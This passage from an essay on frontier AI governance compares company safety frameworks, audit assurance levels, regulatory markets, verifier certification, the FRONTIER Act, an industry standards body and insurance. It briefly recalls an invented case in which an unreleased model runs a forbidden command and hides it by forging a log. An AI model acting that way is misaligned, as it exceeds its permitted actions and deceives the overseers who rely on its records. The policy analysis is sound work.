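The revision also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met those conditions.

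The accusation is therefore correct about persuasion and the effect of competitors, but not about every change. The 2025 version gave self-improvement its own category and added separate reports on whether safeguards were adequate. A company may also have good reasons to revise a framework it wrote when models were much weaker.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. The new version no longer promises this unconditionally, partly because Anthropic argued that pausing alone would achieve little if less careful competitors carried on. That may well be true, but it means people could not depend on the promise under competitive pressure, which is when they most wanted it to hold. State disclosure laws make such changes public but do not prevent them.

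### What an audit could establish

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on preparing for artificial general intelligence until 2024. He then founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of frontier developers. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* quotes an interview in which he said that companies free to decide how outsiders test them "kind of write their own rules".

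In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much a reader can conclude from an audit. They range from a time-limited check of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Auditors get more access and take less on trust at each higher level.

In the earlier example of the forged log, an unreleased model ran a forbidden command and hid it. A Level 1 audit, which resembles the outside testing that companies already arrange, could find that the public version of the model misbehaves in certain tests, but it would probably miss an incident on the company's own servers unless the company mentioned it. Level 2 auditors would have a better chance of finding it, because they could look further into how the company uses its models internally and makes decisions about safety. Level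 3 auditors would rely even less on the company's own account. Only a Level 4 audit would be meant to establish that managers had not removed the incident from the records before the auditors arrived. Two rival countries would need roughly this much assurance before relying on each other's promises about AI.

The proposal recommends Level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Meeting these modest targets would not enable a company to prove that it was not secretly using a dangerous model, so a government worried about deliberate concealment would need inspectors with stronger powers.

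Audits could happen without legislation. Brundage expects that large customers may demand them before buying a model, and that insurers or investors could also demand them, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which could benefit from wider auditing, and current and former employees of frontier developers, though no executives.

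### Regulatory markets

Auditors who check a company against its own framework can't correct a framework that is too weak. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that elected governments set the goals and private regulators compete to find ways of meeting them. They argued that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed AI rules, but that if industry bodies write them instead, engineers end up deciding questions that belong to voters, such as what counts as discrimination.

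The invented office agent, which pays invoices and orders stock, shows how this would work:

1. The government sets an outcome. For instance, companies' agents may cause no more than 10 serious incidents per million tasks.
2. Private regulators apply for licences. One proposes to scan payment records for unusual transactions, while another wants to send the agents fake invoices. The government licenses those that can show their method achieves the outcome.
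3. Each company that sells such an agent has to hire one of the licensed regulators. It can choose on price and convenience, and can switch later. The regulator can set requirements, inspect the company's systems and impose penalties.
4. The government audits the regulators. Suppose it examines 2 million tasks by the clients of each. At the permitted rate it would expect at most about 20 incidents, but it finds 46 among the clients of one regulator. Chance would hardly ever produce so many.
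5. The government can suspend that regulator's licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it. Its clients then have to find another.

Hadfield and Clark intend the regulators to compete on cost and efficiency, while the licence guarantees a minimum quality. A regulator that finds a cheaper way to catch fraudulent invoices can win customers without lowering the standard. The government also has fewer organisations to oversee, in their example 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies.

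Frontier AI is a difficult case for both parts of this argument. There may be no more frontier developers than verifiers, in which case the government would not have fewer organisations to watch. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies would be too few to support a competitive market. The fourth step is an even bigger problem. A government can identify careless verifiers by counting fraudulent payments, but it can't do the same with engineered epidemics. For catastrophic risks, it would have to judge the verifiers' methods, which requires much of the expertise the system was supposed to let it do without.

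Hadfield and Clark also warn that such a market fails if governments don't supervise it. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which the law shielded from liability for mistakes, and the underfunded oversight of Boeing's 737 MAX. Both authors disclosed ties to companies that such regulators would inspect, including Hadfield's role as an adviser to OpenAI when they wrote the paper.

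### Certification in return for legal protection

Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which developers could join a government-authorised private body. The body would check that they met a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect them from tort liability when customers misused their models. Ball favours certifying companies instead of individual models because developers update their models almost weekly and also need good security and internal procedures.

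Ball also points out that competitors risk breaking antitrust law when they share information about safety, and that such bodies could help them share it lawfully.

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the paper, has turned the idea into model legislation. It calls the licensed bodies independent verification organizations. Fathom's *The Solution to the Preemption vs Patchwork Debate* presents them as a "third-way solution", an alternative to both a federal ban on state AI laws and a patchwork of conflicting ones. Fathom's third way therefore mainly addresses who should regulate. It could become empirical governance if verifiers changed their requirements in response to measured harm, but verifiers could also issue certificates for years without learning whether the certificates prevented any harm.

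Under Ball's proposal, the forty hospitals in the invented example generally could not recover their losses from a certified developer, because the gang that broke into them was misusing the model. According to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*, a Fathom speaker described a weaker protection, a rebuttable presumption that a certified company had met the heightened standard. The hospitals could still win, but they would have to overcome that presumption.

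Protection from liability gives a company a reason to join a voluntary certification scheme, and a hospital's negligence claim might fail even without that protection. But if the verifier makes a mistake, the victims lose both the safeguard and some or all of their right to compensation. The offer is least attractive to judgment-proof developers. They could not pay full damages anyway, so they gain little from protection and may not bother with certification.

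Fathom has since accepted part of this criticism. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published in June 2026, calls for mandatory verification for catastrophic risks and voluntary certification for ordinary harm to people and property. Fathom also wants verifiers to test the models themselves instead of just checking a company's paperwork.

No state has adopted the full model. California's SB 813, which would have shielded certified developers from tort liability, failed this session, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Virginia has ordered a study. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a pilot that lets a state department approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help companies in court but would not entirely shield them.

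### The federal proposals

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, the House draft that would have expanded CAISI, on 4 June 2026. The draft would have made large frontier developers hire licensed auditors every six months. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the sponsors later split the package so that each committee could handle its own part. The rules on catastrophic risk became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July.

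Under the bill, a developer would need a licensed verifier if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier could see unredacted records and interview staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so that the developer could not edit or hide bad news. The developer would then have two weeks to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would give an opinion on whether the plan was good enough. The department could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to see whether another verifier reached the same conclusion.

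Unlike the state laws, the bill would require developers to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had yet been hurt. But its standard for verifiers is hard to apply, because they must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They might have to weigh faster medical research against a small and uncertain chance of an epidemic, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree. Hadfield and Clark wanted elected governments to make such choices, but the bill leaves much of the decision to private firms whose methods the department has approved.

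Officials could also use the evidence to narrow the bill's coverage, by raising the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but they could not lower the thresholds to widen it. If a cheaply trained model turned out to be dangerous, extending the bill to similar models would require a new law.

None of this is in force. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. The July version would stop states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would override. Trahan's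 new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the bill itself. Democrats will control both chambers from January, when a new Congress begins and any unfinished bill must be reintroduced.

### The industry's own standards body

In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation that polices American brokers under government supervision, and the firms it oversees fund it. Hassabis's body would get most of its money from AI companies, but independent members would form a majority of its board, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Developers would share models up to 30 days before release.

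The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models* adds that the body would initially update its tests every quarter and eventually write secret ones, so that developers could not train their models to pass. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had argued in June for a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models.

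Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of 2026. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Two weeks later, Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight but now planned to set up their own authority.

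That change matters because FINRA's power comes from the law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and a broker it expels loses its business. An AI company that disliked a test result could leave a voluntary body, and a foreign developer might never join. The body could still help develop better tests and share information about attacks, but it would have much less influence over a company that badly wanted to release a model.

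### Can a developer's chosen verifier be strict?

The Institute for Law & AI objects that, under most of these schemes, developers would choose and pay their own verifiers.

A verifier could have a strong financial incentive to be lenient. Suppose a hypothetical verifier has five clients, each paying $10 million a year, and discovers a serious fault in one client's safeguards. If it reports the fault, there is a 40% chance that the client will hire a more lenient competitor next year, so reporting costs the verifier $4 million on average. If it ignores the fault, the government may repeat the assessment, discover the omission and revoke the verifier's licence, which would cost it the full $50 million from its five clients. Counting only next year's income, the verifier earns more on average by staying silent if the chance of discovery is below 8%.

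If the market has five developers and five verifiers, with one client each, losing a licence would cost a verifier only $10 million, so the chance of discovery has to exceed 40%. The government could instead let one verifier serve all five developers, which would give it more to lose, but then verifiers would not compete. This is a serious problem for frontier AI, where a handful of companies would be the only customers.

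Supporters reply that verifiers would have to answer to the government as well as to their clients. Fathom emphasises that the FRONTIER Act would let officials revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate in practice. The bill also requires officials to write rules on conflicts of interest. Hadfield and Clark expect verifiers to expose cheating by their competitors. These measures would help, especially if the department repeated assessments often. They would work least well for rare catastrophes, because a lenient verifier might keep its licence for many years before anything went wrong.

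The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they have assessed, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, since one mistake could bankrupt them. But this protection repeats part of the arrangement that Hadfield and Clark criticised for credit rating agencies. The difference is that the Commerce Department would supervise AI verifiers, so the safety of the protection depends on how good that supervision is.

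The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Suppose the fault in the example adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a $10 billion claim. An insurer that covers the claim would expect to lose $10 million by ignoring the fault but only $4 million by annoying its client, so it has a reason to be strict even if no official checks its work. The institute also points out that a fire-resistant house protects its neighbours, so a company that insures the whole street gains more from the improvement than the owner does. Similarly, an insurer that covered several AI developers could profit from safety research that helped all of them.

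However, insurers have to be able to see the risk. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* finds that insurers of businesses that use AI often don't know which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced the risk without verifying their customers' security. Insurers would also have little reason to worry about catastrophic losses above their coverage limits.

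Insurers could choose the verifiers, and developers could pay for them through their insurance premiums. Each verifier would then work for the company that loses money if the verifier misses a fault. For catastrophes too large to insure, a government could collect fees from all frontier developers and assign the verifiers itself. According to Fathom, Anthropic's June proposal includes pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. In the invented example, a verifier would lose nothing by reporting the fault, because the developer could not replace its verifier. Developers might then lobby the officials who assign the verifiers, so those officials would need protection from both the industry and their own government.
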